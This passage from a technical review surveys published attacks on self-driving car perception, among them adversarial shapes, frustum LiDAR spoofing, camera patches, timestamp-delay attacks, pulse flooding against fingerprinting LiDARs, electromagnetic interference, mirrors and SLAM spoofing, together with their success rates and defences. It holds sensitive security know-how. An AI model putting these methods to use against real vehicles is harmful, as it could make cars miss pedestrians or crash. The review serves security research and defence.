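A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it barely affects the LiDAR data. A spoofing laser adds LiDAR points, but nobody had shown that it could fool a camera-based detector at the same time. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, recognised that an object's shape affects both sensors, because it determines where laser pulses bounce back and how the object looks in an image. They looked for a shape that neither sensor's network would recognise as an obstacle.

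The researchers began with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, made of many small flat faces. Software placed it in a recorded road scene and worked out which pixels it would cover and which laser pulses it would reflect. The fusion system processed the resulting image and laser data, and an optimiser calculated which way to move each corner of the model to lower the system's confidence that an object was there. Attacks of this kind typically repeat the cycle thousands of times. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken.

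The optimiser needs a gradient, a measure of how much a tiny change in shape would alter the result. Driving systems often sort LiDAR points into a grid of cells and pass on only summaries, such as the average height of the points in each cell. Moving a point slightly usually changes nothing, but the result can change sharply when the point crosses into another cell, so the optimiser lacks a useful gradient. While designing the object, Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a point is in a cell with a smooth approximation.

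The researchers tested three types of object, each in 100 KITTI scenes, against the fusion algorithms in Apollo and in Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of Autoware. The attack succeeded more than 91 per cent of the time for every combination of object and algorithm. Objects designed for one algorithm still worked against another about 75 per cent of the time on average. The 91 per cent figure assumes a white-box attacker who also has camera and LiDAR data from the road in question. The 75 per cent figure is a better guide to what a less informed attacker could do, though it covers only a few algorithms of similar age.

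This is the clearest case against multiplying the miss rates of two sensors, because one object makes both fail in the same frame. The object hides only itself, so an attacker could use it to make a car drive into a solid cone but not to hide the delivery van. Cao and colleagues argued that a separate emergency brake using radar or ultrasound would not reliably protect the car, citing a study in which such brakes in popular vehicles failed to prevent a crash 60 per cent of the time. Radar may also be little help with a hollow plastic cone, since plastic reflects radio waves weakly.

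The attack dates from 2021, and both driving stacks have changed since. More recent work includes *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, which Shahriar and colleagues cite alongside Cao's paper as an example of attacks that compromise several kinds of sensor together.

### False points along the camera's line of sight

Attacking the LiDAR alone seems less promising, because the camera data should conflict with the false LiDAR data. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested this in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* by adding false LiDAR points in the pattern of a partly hidden car to KITTI scenes, without considering what the camera recorded there. Three of the four fusion models tested rejected the false car in about 95 per cent of cases or more. The fourth,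 EPNet, did badly, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections on KITTI were false even without an attack.

They then looked for places where the camera could not contradict the LiDAR. Put the camera at the origin, with X measured sideways, Y vertically and Z forwards. For a lens with focal length f, a point in the world lands on the image at

u = f·X/Z and v = f·Y/Z

If X, Y and Z all double, u and v stay the same. A pixel therefore gives the direction to an object but not its distance. A van 2 metres wide and 25 metres away covers the same columns of the image as an object 2.56 metres wide and 32 metres away.

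Lines drawn from the camera through the four corners of a box around the van in the image form a pyramid that extends into the street, with its tip at the camera. The van fills a slice of this pyramid. Cutting off the tip gives a shape called a frustum. The camera detection places a vehicle somewhere in the frustum, so false LiDAR points anywhere inside it are consistent with the image, and the attacker can put them in front of the van or behind it. A LiDAR on the roof is close to the camera, so the same pyramid roughly describes its view.

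In one KITTI example, Hallyburton and colleagues took a car that was 25 metres away and had returned 238 LiDAR points, and added 20 false points scattered at random about 7 metres beyond it. The fusion model Frustum PointNet then reported the car at the position of the false points. Because this model looks for exactly one 3D object in each camera box, it reported nothing at the car's true position. For a vehicle following the car, that could be worse than an ordinary false object, because the gap ahead seems about 7 metres longer than it is.

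The frustum attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker needs to know nothing about the detector, only roughly where the target vehicle is. Randomly scattered points worked about as well as a careful copy of a car's outline. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on eight perception systems and checked whether the successful attacks got past CARLO, an existing defence.

| System | Sensors and type of fusion | Attacks that CARLO missed |
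|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR only | 100% |
| PointRCNN | LiDAR only | 99.9% |
| PIXOR | LiDAR only | 92.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | Camera detections select the LiDAR points | 99.76% |
| Frustum-ConvNet | Camera detections select the LiDAR points | 100% |
| AVOD | Learned features | 100% |
| EPNet | Learned features | 99.9% |
| Baidu Apollo | Separate detections, merged later | not tested |

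CARLO checks whether laser pulses pass through a supposedly solid object, one of the clues that could settle a disagreement between two sensors. It fails here because the real car in front of the ghost blocks nearly all the genuine pulses that would otherwise pass through it. An attacker can also make CARLO discard a real vehicle by placing false points behind it, so that pulses seem to have passed through the vehicle. With 200 false points, this removed vehicles 50 metres away in more than 40 per cent of attempts.

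ShadowCatcher, which checks whether the shadow behind a detected object looks natural, also missed most of the frustum attacks, and it rejected well over half of the real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the defences because the designers had not released their code. Their version of ShadowCatcher performed worse than the original paper reported. They attributed this partly to that paper's use of true object positions, which a real car would not have.

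For target vehicles between 15 and 60 metres away, nearly 100 per cent were "attackable" with a ghost object, except for a dip with Frustum-ConvNet beyond 40 metres. A vehicle counted as attackable if at least one combination of settings worked, so the rate can be high even if most attempts fail. The settings ranged from 2 to 200 points and from 10 metres in front of the vehicle to 30 metres behind it. If each of 500 settings had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99 per cent of vehicles. Sixty points were enough to come close to the full rate, but only at the best distance for each vehicle, which an attacker on the road would not know. The same caveat applies to object removal, which was possible for about half the vehicles at 35 metres with every system except EPNet.

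The experiment covered only the first seven systems in the table, with over 75 million combinations of vehicle and settings. Hallyburton and colleagues tested Apollo in a separate simulator case study. The evidence for the attack on fusion as a whole therefore comes from four older models with a great deal of data and one complete driving stack with very little.

They also tested whether a tracker would accept the ghost, by feeding the output of Frustum PointNet to a Kalman filter with the kind of outlier gate described earlier. At an intersection, they added ten groups of 65 points over two seconds, placing each group so that the ghost appeared to accelerate towards the car. Eight of the ten groups got through both the detector and the gate, and the filter predicted a collision about a second later. In a motorway case, five false positions in one second made the vehicle ahead appear to pull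 away. A car with adaptive cruise control might then speed up towards it.

Both cases support Zhang and colleagues' view that a moving ghost at medium range can succeed through tracking. However, the researchers chose the scenes and gave no success rate over many drives.

### A patch that affects only the camera data

Cheng and colleagues took the opposite route and left the LiDAR data untouched. On the scores given above, the camera adds little to a fused detector, so one might expect a corrupted image to take little away. But the network mixes the features from the two sensors before it decides whether an object is there. In simplified form, the mixed features are

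c = W·a + V·b

where a holds the camera features, b the LiDAR features, and W and V are weights that the network learned in training. If a patch changes the camera features by Δ, the mixed features change by W·Δ. The LiDAR features are still correct, but nothing in the sum removes the error. Later layers may suppress it or amplify it. A small W limits the damage, but the attacker can search for a pattern that makes Δ large in the directions where W is also large.

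The researchers first mapped which parts of an image each model was sensitive to, using an optimiser that could change any pixel but was penalised for changing many. Four of the six fusion models were sensitive to changes on the objects, while the two BEVFusion models were sensitive almost everywhere, including on empty road.

They then designed two kinds of patch for nuScenes scenes. The first covered one square metre on the back of the vehicle ahead. The second measured 2 by 2.5 metres and lay on the road 7 metres in front of the car. The table shows the model's average confidence in the vehicle ahead with and without the first patch, and the mAP for all objects with and without the second.

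| Model | Confidence in patched vehicle | mAP with patch on the road |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |

The tests counted a detection only if its confidence reached 0.3, so on average every model failed to detect the patched vehicle. Detection of the other vehicles and pedestrians hardly changed. Fusion made the car less safe here than LiDAR alone would have, because a LiDAR-only detector would not have processed the image.

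The patch on the road is more troubling in one respect, because it affected pedestrians and vehicles that the attacker had never touched. It worked only on the BEVFusion models. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models used a Swin Transformer, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another, whereas most of the others used ResNet, which works mainly on small neighbourhoods. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. They therefore recommend ResNet, but the evidence is a change in one model's sensitivity map, and ResNet would not protect the car from a patch on the vehicle ahead, which worked on all six models.

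The main results come from only two recorded scenes. For each, Cheng and colleagues designed the patch on the first half of the frames and tested it on the second. In the road scene, the recording car stood at a traffic light throughout, so the patch worked on new arrangements of traffic at the same junction, but the test does not show whether it would work at another. The attack is also white-box, meaning that the attacker needs full knowledge of the model. This assumption is common in the field, and 20 of the 29 adversarial attacks on camera perception in Li and colleagues' survey are white-box.

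The patch's effect also depends on distance. In a separate test with a larger patch on the road, BEVFusion-PKU lost 59 to 71 per cent of its mAP with the patch 7 to 9 metres away, about 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 14 metres to stop, even with firm braking (at 7 metres per second squared) and no reaction time, so it should have detected a pedestrian and started to brake before the patch began to work. The danger is greater for a car moving off from a standstill, the situation Cheng and colleagues chose. A square-metre patch on a vehicle worked from further away, cutting DeepInteraction's confidence by 78 per cent at 15 metres.

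To check that the pattern still worked when printed, they photographed three people on a closed road, with and without a printed patch, positioned like three pedestrians in a nuScenes scene. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames with the photographs and kept the recorded LiDAR data. Average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This is a clever intermediate step between a recording and a road test, although the LiDAR never scanned the photographed people or the patch.

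Cheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that Apollo and Autoware.AI still merged each sensor's finished detections instead of using these feature-level models. In those systems, a patch could have corrupted the camera's detections without affecting the LiDAR's. By 2025, Shahriar and colleagues described BEVFusion as widely used in industry-grade stacks, including Autoware, so the weaknesses of these models now matter more in practice.

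### Old data with a new timestamp

Sensors run at different rates, so the fusion software has to decide which image belongs with which LiDAR scan. It usually compares the timestamps attached to the data and accepts the closest pair if the gap is within a tolerance, such as a tenth of a second. It does not check whether the two recordings show the same moment. Shahriar and colleagues designed DejaVu, an attack that exploits this by getting the software to pair a current image with an old scan, or the reverse, without altering any pixels or LiDAR points.

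The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, which is a much stronger requirement than a printed patch or a laser at the roadside. With that access, according to Shahriar and colleagues, the attacker can disturb the signal that synchronizes the sensors' clocks, alter timestamps on a computer that handles a sensor, or impersonate a sensor on the messaging system and resend its old data. They suggest the attacker could get in through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment or communications system, or a compromised supplier. An attacker with that much access might have simpler ways to cause a crash, but DejaVu has the advantage that checking the content of the data would reveal no forgery.

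According to the abstract, delaying LiDAR data by one frame reduced mAP for cars by up to 88.5 per cent, and delaying camera data by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73 per cent. The first figure is the relative fall for MVXNet on KITTI, from 84.1 to 9.7. The fall was 60.9 per cent for pedestrians and 55.1 per cent for cyclists.

The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the drop. A KITTI frame lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres, so a scan that is one frame old places the stopped van 1.4 metres further away than it is. For a van 5 metres long, the overlap between the reported box and the true one would be about 56 per cent. KITTI's usual rule would count that as one miss and one false object, even though the planner would still receive a report of a van. Shahriar and colleagues show that with a longer delay of five frames, boxes slide back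 towards the objects' earlier positions and some objects disappear altogether.

MVXNet is also a poor example of fusion. Delaying its camera data made almost no difference, so it behaves much like a LiDAR-only detector, which would also put its boxes where the cars had been if its LiDAR data were delayed. The result shows that the camera data did not correct the LiDAR error, but not that combining the two sensors made detection worse.

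BEVFusion is a better guide to current models. On nuScenes, when the LiDAR was one frame late, its mAP fell from 88.8 to 30.5 for cars and from 88.1 to 57.2 for pedestrians. Longer LiDAR delays did little further harm. When both sensors were one frame late, the score for cars fell to 9.6. The data from the two sensors then matched but showed an outdated scene, so the current camera image seems to have been worth about 20 points when only the LiDAR was late. One frame may also be a longer delay on nuScenes than on KITTI, because the LiDAR scans 20 times a second but labelled frames are half a second apart.

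The second headline result is a 73 per cent fall in multiple object tracking accuracy for cars in MMF-JDT, a model that detects and tracks objects together. This score is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false objects and identity switches) to real objects, counted over the whole recording. If 100 real objects produce 10 misses, 5 false objects and 2 switches, the accuracy is 0.83. Shahriar and colleagues plot the accuracy before and after the fall but do not give the values in the text. The camera mattered more than the LiDAR in this model. The researchers suggest that colour and texture help it recognise the same car from one frame to the next better than a sparse cloud of points does.

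Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered tracking accuracy by 1.4 per cent, while random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5 per cent. The tracker can follow a scene that is consistently half a second old. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 7 metres in that time, so the steady delay could be dangerous on the road even though it hardly affects measured accuracy.

All these figures come from delaying frames in the recordings. To show that an attacker could cause such delays, the team built a network of four computers that replayed KITTI data, and used one to disturb the others' clocks. The fusion software then accepted pairs of frames whose true times were further apart than its tolerance allowed. These timing errors came in bursts, whereas the detector tests on recorded data used a constant delay.

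They also replayed old LiDAR data to Autoware in a simulator. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These runs show that stale LiDAR data can cause dangerous errors in a full driving system. But the simulated car detected objects mainly with LiDAR and used its camera for traffic lights, so the crash is little evidence of whether a camera would have prevented it.

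As a defence, Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector on normal driving to learn how well camera and LiDAR features usually match over three successive pairs. For constant delays, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one was 97 per cent on KITTI and 99 per cent on nuScenes. For random delays, the figures were 92 and 88 per cent. Even with these scores, false alarms could be frequent, because a car processes many pairs a second. At ten pairs a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The researchers also propose signing timestamps cryptographically, which would block some of these attacks without comparing features.

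### What a fixed recording leaves out

In a recording, the car always follows the route and speed of the person who drove it. If a detector loses a van ahead for half a second, the recorded frames that follow do not change. In a real car, the planner might accelerate during that half second, and the van would then be closer and look larger in the following frames. The detector might find it more easily, or the car might have no room left to stop. A score averaged over the recording cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

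The average also doesn't reflect the order of the errors. A detector that misses the van in every second frame can have the same mAP as one that misses it for the last half of the approach, even though tracking would fill most of the gaps in the first case. Hallyburton and colleagues' two tracking cases address this, but they had to test Apollo in stages because they could not alter the simulator's sensor data while it was running. They recorded a normal drive, added the false points afterwards, let Apollo choose its controls from the altered recording and then played the controls back. Apollo braked hard for the false object, but because the sensor data came from the earlier drive, it never had to deal with the results of its own braking.

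The alterations also only approximate real attacks. Pasting 60 points into a file is easier than placing them with a laser from a moving car, and Hallyburton and colleagues had demonstrated the physical attack only with the spoofer and the victim standing still. In delay attacks, random variation in real network traffic would make the attacker's timing less precise. Shahriar and colleagues also point out that real systems typically run at higher frame rates than their recordings, so one late frame would usually be a smaller error.

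None of these teams tested the perception software of a robotaxi in service. Cheng and colleagues did not test their patches on a complete self-driving vehicle either, because of the cost and danger. In their road scene, the car stays at the traffic light throughout, so the mAP measures how many pedestrians the model missed but not whether the car would have driven towards one.

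## Physical tests on sensors and production vehicles

Physical tests show how much of an attack still works under real conditions. A researcher who adds false LiDAR points to a recording can put them exactly where they do the most harm, but an attacker on a road has to get a signal into a small moving sensor, perhaps in bright sunlight, and the sensor may reject signals that are not its own. Most physical tests don't test a complete vehicle, because the researchers attack a real sensor and then run a detector on its recording.

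Until recently, the evidence on LiDAR attacks came from tests at short distances and very low speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier physical tests. The fastest approach was 5 km/h, the longest range was 15 metres, and driving software did not control the vehicle in any of them.

### Aiming at a moving sensor

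A laser aimed one degree off misses by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. The attacker also has to find the LiDAR, which looks tiny from that far away. Earlier teams had trained a network to spot it in ordinary camera images. When Sato and colleagues tried this, it worked every time at 5 metres and never at 10. They then used an infrared camera, which detects the infrared light a LiDAR constantly emits, and located three LiDAR models at 20 metres in at least 90 per cent of attempts.

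Sunlight makes it harder to find the LiDAR in an infrared image. In one outdoor trial, the brightest spot in the image was a street light reflecting the sun. A method that chose the brightest spot found the LiDAR in only 68 per cent of frames, while a network that compared several successive frames found it in 95 per cent.

A car's speed makes it harder to keep a roadside spoofer aimed at it, but mainly at close range. Suppose a car passes a spoofer at 60 km/h, 3 metres away at the closest point. When the car is 100 metres away, its direction from the spoofer changes by only about 0.3 degrees a second. This rises to about 3 degrees a second at 30 metres and 26 at 10 metres. It may be too late for the car to stop by the time the attacker has the most trouble keeping aim.

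### Protections inside newer LiDARs

Many older LiDARs fire their pulses in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict when and in which direction the next will leave. The attacker can then time false echoes to make a wall appear at a chosen distance. An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the pulse left, for example, makes the LiDAR register a point 15 metres away.

Pulse timing randomisation makes a LiDAR fire at unpredictable times. If the timing varied by 200 nanoseconds, fake points meant to form one wall would scatter over 30 metres. This defeats attacks that need synchronisation, but an attacker can hide an object without it. In a high-frequency removal attack, the spoofer floods the LiDAR with rapid pulses. The LiDAR records these instead of the real echoes, so scattered noise replaces the points from a real pedestrian.

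Pulse fingerprinting is a better defence against flooding. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but Sato and colleagues measured two LiDARs that send pulses in pairs, with a varying gap between the two pulses. The LiDAR presumably accepts an echo only if its gap matches the one just sent. However, it cannot require an exact match, so a dense enough flood will contain acceptable pairs by chance. Firing a laser that fast overheats it and weakens the pulses. The researchers avoided this by flooding the LiDAR only while it was scanning towards the object they wanted to hide. The attack is grey-box because it requires rough knowledge of the scan's timing.

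In stationary tests, the attack removed all the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high from one fingerprinting LiDAR, the Hesai AT128, and 96 per cent from another, the Hesai XT32. The older flooding attack removed at most about 20 per cent. Widening the window to 60 degrees cut the removal rate on the XT32 to 38 per cent, because the laser had less time to cool. In a 15-second outdoor test, Apollo's LiDAR detector failed 98 per cent of the time to detect a car parked 12 metres from an XT32.

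Manufacturers introduced both protections to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and security was a side benefit. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses and therefore more laser energy, but eye safety limits how much energy a LiDAR can emit.

### A car at 60 km/h

For the main driving test, the team placed their spoofer beside a private road and had a pedestrian stand 10 metres from it, just outside the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the spoofer and pedestrian at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The spoofer began attacking when the car was about 110 metres away. It tracked the LiDAR only from side to side, so the test needed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height.

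The researchers used the older flooding attack against a Livox Horizon, which lacks fingerprinting, and the new one against an AT128. They fed the Horizon's scans to a detector released by its manufacturer and the AT128's scans to Apollo's LiDAR detector, with no camera or radar data. The table gives the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The no-attack figures are 100 per cent minus the reported detection rates.

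| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon result is strong. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop once the brakes act. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 20 metres and the system takes half a second to respond, the car is still doing nearly 40 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian's position.

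The AT128 result is much weaker than the reported 100 per cent success beyond 40 metres suggests. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack as with it. The attack clearly worked further out, but a car that detected the pedestrian at 30 metres and reacted quickly would normally have time to stop. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success at shorter range to scans in which their receiver failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, so the spoofer did not fire. They suggest predicting the timing from earlier scans but had not built this.

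The number of scans is also small. At 60 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so if the LiDAR scans ten times a second, four runs yield only about two dozen scans for each cell of the table.

To test ghost objects, the team used a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older LiDAR with a fixed firing pattern. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, they injected a false wall that averaged 1,016 points at 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car, but only 248 points at 50 to 60 metres. A ghost may trigger hard braking after only a few scans, whereas a removal attack has to keep working until the car can no longer stop in time.

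### Putting driving software in control

The same team then attacked a small self-driving vehicle controlled by Autoware.AI, again with the VLP-32c. In the removal test, the vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable model of an SUV. It stopped 7 metres short of the model without the attack, but drove into it under attack. In the ghost test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

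These tests provide system-level evidence from a real vehicle, which very few studies of sensor attacks do. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The LiDAR had no fingerprinting, the vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points without using a camera, and the team ran the tests only at night for safety, so never in sunlight. No run combined high speed, a LiDAR with fingerprinting and driving software in control of the vehicle.

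Sato and colleagues think fusion with cameras and radar might reduce the harm from attacks but is far from a sufficient defence. Their vehicle did not use fusion, so its crash doesn't show whether fusion would have helped. With a working camera, the outcome would depend on how the software resolves disagreement between the sensors, as it did with the stopped van. Sato and colleagues also recommend that manufacturers strengthen randomisation and fingerprinting, and that vehicles check whether a sensor is still delivering usable data. Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern that software should be able to recognise. It is less clear what a car should do next, though slowing down would usually help.

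The spoofer cost about $2,300, not counting over $11,000 of laboratory equipment, some of which cheaper devices could replace. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies working on automated driving. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate. The team did not attack a commercial robotaxi, and they note that operators such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures.

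### Interference with the electronics

Laser spoofing needs a clear line to the sensor's optics. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference to bypass the optics. Wires and circuit tracks inside the LiDAR act as unintended antennas, so a strong radio signal can disturb the circuit that times the echoes. It can also disturb the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's temperature, power supply or motor. The LiDAR may then detect a fault that does not exist and discard its data or shut down as a precaution.

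The team tested five commercial LiDARs. Depending on the model and signal, they could distort measured distances, erase points, add false ones or switch the sensor off. In one older model they produced over 16,000 false points, compared with fewer than 3,000 in earlier laser attacks, because the interference affected almost all of the LiDAR's 360-degree view. Switching a LiDAR off required an antenna within 30 or 50 centimetres, depending on the model. However, the sensor stayed off until someone restarted it, so an attacker could switch off the LiDAR of a car waiting at a red light and then leave.

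In the moving tests, a car carrying an older LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16, drove at less than 10 km/h while someone in another car pointed an antenna at it. The attacker tried to hide their own car from a detector that used only LiDAR data. When the attacker drove close to the victim, the attack hid the car in 436 of 500 frames (87.2 per cent). When the attacker parked at the roadside and the victim turned, it hid the car in 167 of 200 frames (83.5 per cent), at distances of up to 4 metres. Each figure comes from five runs, and neighbouring frames are alike, so the effective sample sizes are smaller than the frame counts.

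This attack needs much less accurate aim than a laser but has a far shorter range. A vehicle hidden only when it is within 4 metres can still be dangerous in slow traffic or during a lane change. The attack can't hide a stopped van from a car approaching at 50 km/h unless the attacker travels alongside the car.

Jin and colleagues tested fusion only against the mildest effect, a random distance error of up to 10 centimetres. They added this error to KITTI recordings and ran two LiDAR-only detectors and three that fused camera and LiDAR data. Every model kept more than 92 per cent of its original score, and the fused models generally lost less than the LiDAR-only ones. The weakest fused model merged the finished detections from separate camera and LiDAR detectors. These results do not show how a fused system would perform when interference erases all of a car's points. The team did not test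 the attack on a commercial self-driving vehicle or with driving software in control.

### Mirrors, films and stripes

An attacker may be able to fool a LiDAR with a mirror, without transmitting anything. If a pulse hits the mirror, bounces to a wall and returns the same way, the LiDAR calculates the wall's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. A mirror 10 metres away that reflects a wall 5 metres from it produces a false point 15 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting pulses that would have hit it. Neither of the protections in newer models would reject the reflected pulses, because they are the LiDAR's own and have the right timing and fingerprint.

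*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects on an electric car running Autoware.AI, with an object detector that used only LiDAR data. With larger mirrors, the detector labelled the reflection a car, with a confidence of up to 74 per cent. When Autoware drove towards the mirrors at 8 km/h, it stopped for the phantom in every successful attack, but the paper does not report how many attempts failed. The angle of the mirrors determined when the phantom appeared. At one angle it appeared only at the last moment and the car braked abruptly, while at another the car stopped well before the turn.

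The evidence for attacks that hide objects is weaker. Yahia and colleagues placed a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone's points disappeared at every angle tested, and the map of free space showed a clear road. They did not let Autoware drive towards the hidden cone. The mirror is also a new obstacle in front of the cone, and a camera might well detect it.

The researchers then used measurements from these trials to simulate a phantom at a junction. The simulated car braked from just over 25 km/h and the car behind ran into it. The car behind used simple rules and reacted late, so the collision depends partly on how the researchers modelled that car.

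A thermal camera helped detect the attacks in their trials. The phantom had no heat signature, and the mirror hiding the cone appeared as a cool rectangle against the warmer road. Hot weather can reduce such contrasts. They also proposed software that flags disagreements between LiDAR and other sensors, but only as a concept.

Attackers can also alter the light entering a sensor. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, a 2026 paper from the VehicleSec symposium, concerns optical films placed over cameras and LiDARs. A film could bend incoming light slightly and shift where objects appear to be, much as a slipped camera mount does. A film on one sensor would make the camera and LiDAR readings conflict. Matching films on both could shift the readings together, so comparing them would not reveal the attack. In either case, an attacker would need physical access to the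 vehicle, and the film would have to remain undisturbed.

Striped patterns exploit a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views of the same scene. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have focal length f (in pixels), a feature that shifts by s pixels between the two images is at a distance of

Z = f·B / s

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and cameras B = 0.3 metres apart, a surface 25 metres away shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. If identical stripes repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour, measure a shift of 8 or 16 pixels, and put the surface at 37.5 or 18.75 metres. Researchers at the University of Florida have used striped patterns to mislead stereo depth estimates. The second camera offers little redundancy here because both cameras record the same ambiguous stripes. A LiDAR should be much harder to mislead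 in this way because it times an echo instead of matching stripes.

### Losing the position on the map

A car can also use its LiDAR to work out where it is. The usual method is scan matching, in which software shifts and rotates the latest scan until it fits an earlier scan or a map. To correct its estimate, the software divides the mismatch by a measure of how firmly the surroundings fix the position. In one direction, the correction is roughly

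correction = b / λ

where b sums the mismatches and λ is large if many surfaces fix the position in that direction. In a long tunnel with smooth walls, λ is large from side to side but small along the tunnel, because the scan fits almost equally well further forward or back. With suitable units, a false mismatch of 2 moves the estimate by 2 centimetres if λ is 100 and by 2 metres if λ is 1.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find places where an attack would do most harm. It looks for stretches of a route where the surfaces that fix the weakest direction all lie in one part of the sensor's view, so that a single spoofer can remove or overwrite them. In simulation, removal attacks from positions chosen this way caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random positions.

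The researchers then attacked a real ground vehicle and measured the error in the position that each of three algorithms estimated.

| Algorithm | Points removed | False wall added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

Their claim of errors above 4.2 metres on all three algorithms therefore holds only for removal. The false walls caused smaller errors than in simulation because the spoofer could fill only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. Even the smallest error in the table would be serious, since they cite an estimate that a car on a local road touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres. But these are errors in the vehicle's estimated path, and the vehicle did not steer itself off the road. The researchers had also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres to create vulnerable stretches on the course.

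None of the three algorithms combined LiDAR with another sensor. Nagata and colleagues suggested inertial sensors as a countermeasure, because a laser cannot change the acceleration they measure. A follow-up by some of the same researchers casts doubt on that advice.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) targets places with many walls and corners, where λ is large in every direction. Earlier attacks injected a curved wall, whose false mismatches pulled the estimate in different directions and partly cancelled out. The new attack uses flat or angled shapes whose mismatches pull it in the same direction. It also moves the false wall between scans, by too little for the software to discard it as an outlier, so the errors accumulate.

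In simulation, the share of attacks that caused an error of at least 3 metres rose from 22.8 to 87.2 per cent. The tests covered KISS-ICP, which uses only LiDAR, and two algorithms that fuse LiDAR with inertial data, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM. All three also failed almost every time in a physical test indoors. However, the 100 trials for each algorithm were repeated runs of the software on recorded sensor data, not 100 separate physical attacks. The LiDAR was a VLP-16, and the researchers say timing randomisation or fingerprinting may limit the attack on newer models.

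Fusion probably did not help because of the Kalman filter weighting described earlier. Inertial errors grow quickly, so the software normally gives the LiDAR heavy weight when correcting them, and it can then correct good inertial data with a false LiDAR position.

The defence from the same paper calculates the vehicle's movement from inertial sensors alone, a method known as dead reckoning, and compares the speed and direction with those from scan matching. If they differ too much, the vehicle discards the LiDAR position, continues on dead reckoning and restarts scan matching after the attack. In simulation, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct, and the detector caught 97 per cent of the cases it should have. The researchers did not test the defence in the physical experiment, and its settings may need adjusting for an unfamiliar route.

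Dead reckoning is accurate only for a short time. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.05 × t². That is 10 centimetres after two seconds, but 2.5 metres after ten. Wheel sensors can slow this drift. A car could use that time to stop safely, but perhaps not to finish its journey if the spoofing continues.

An attacker may also be able to disturb the inertial sensors. Many small gyroscopes contain a vibrating structure, and sound at its resonant frequency can make them register false rotation. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues found resonances in 7 of the 15 gyroscope types they tested. They then played sound at two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one of them lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The loudspeaker was mounted on the drone,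 so the trials do not establish the range of such an attack. They do show that a drone has little time to recover, because its flight controller constantly relies on the gyroscope to stay level.

### Traffic signs in cars on sale

All the vehicles so far were research platforms or carried sensors that the researchers had fitted. Cars on sale also have perception systems that can be attacked, and traffic sign recognition is one of the easiest to test. A camera reads speed limits or stop signs, and the car shows them to the driver or, in some models, uses them to control its speed. Researchers had published many printed patterns and stickers that hide a sign from such software or make it report one that is not there, but they had mostly tested them on academic models.

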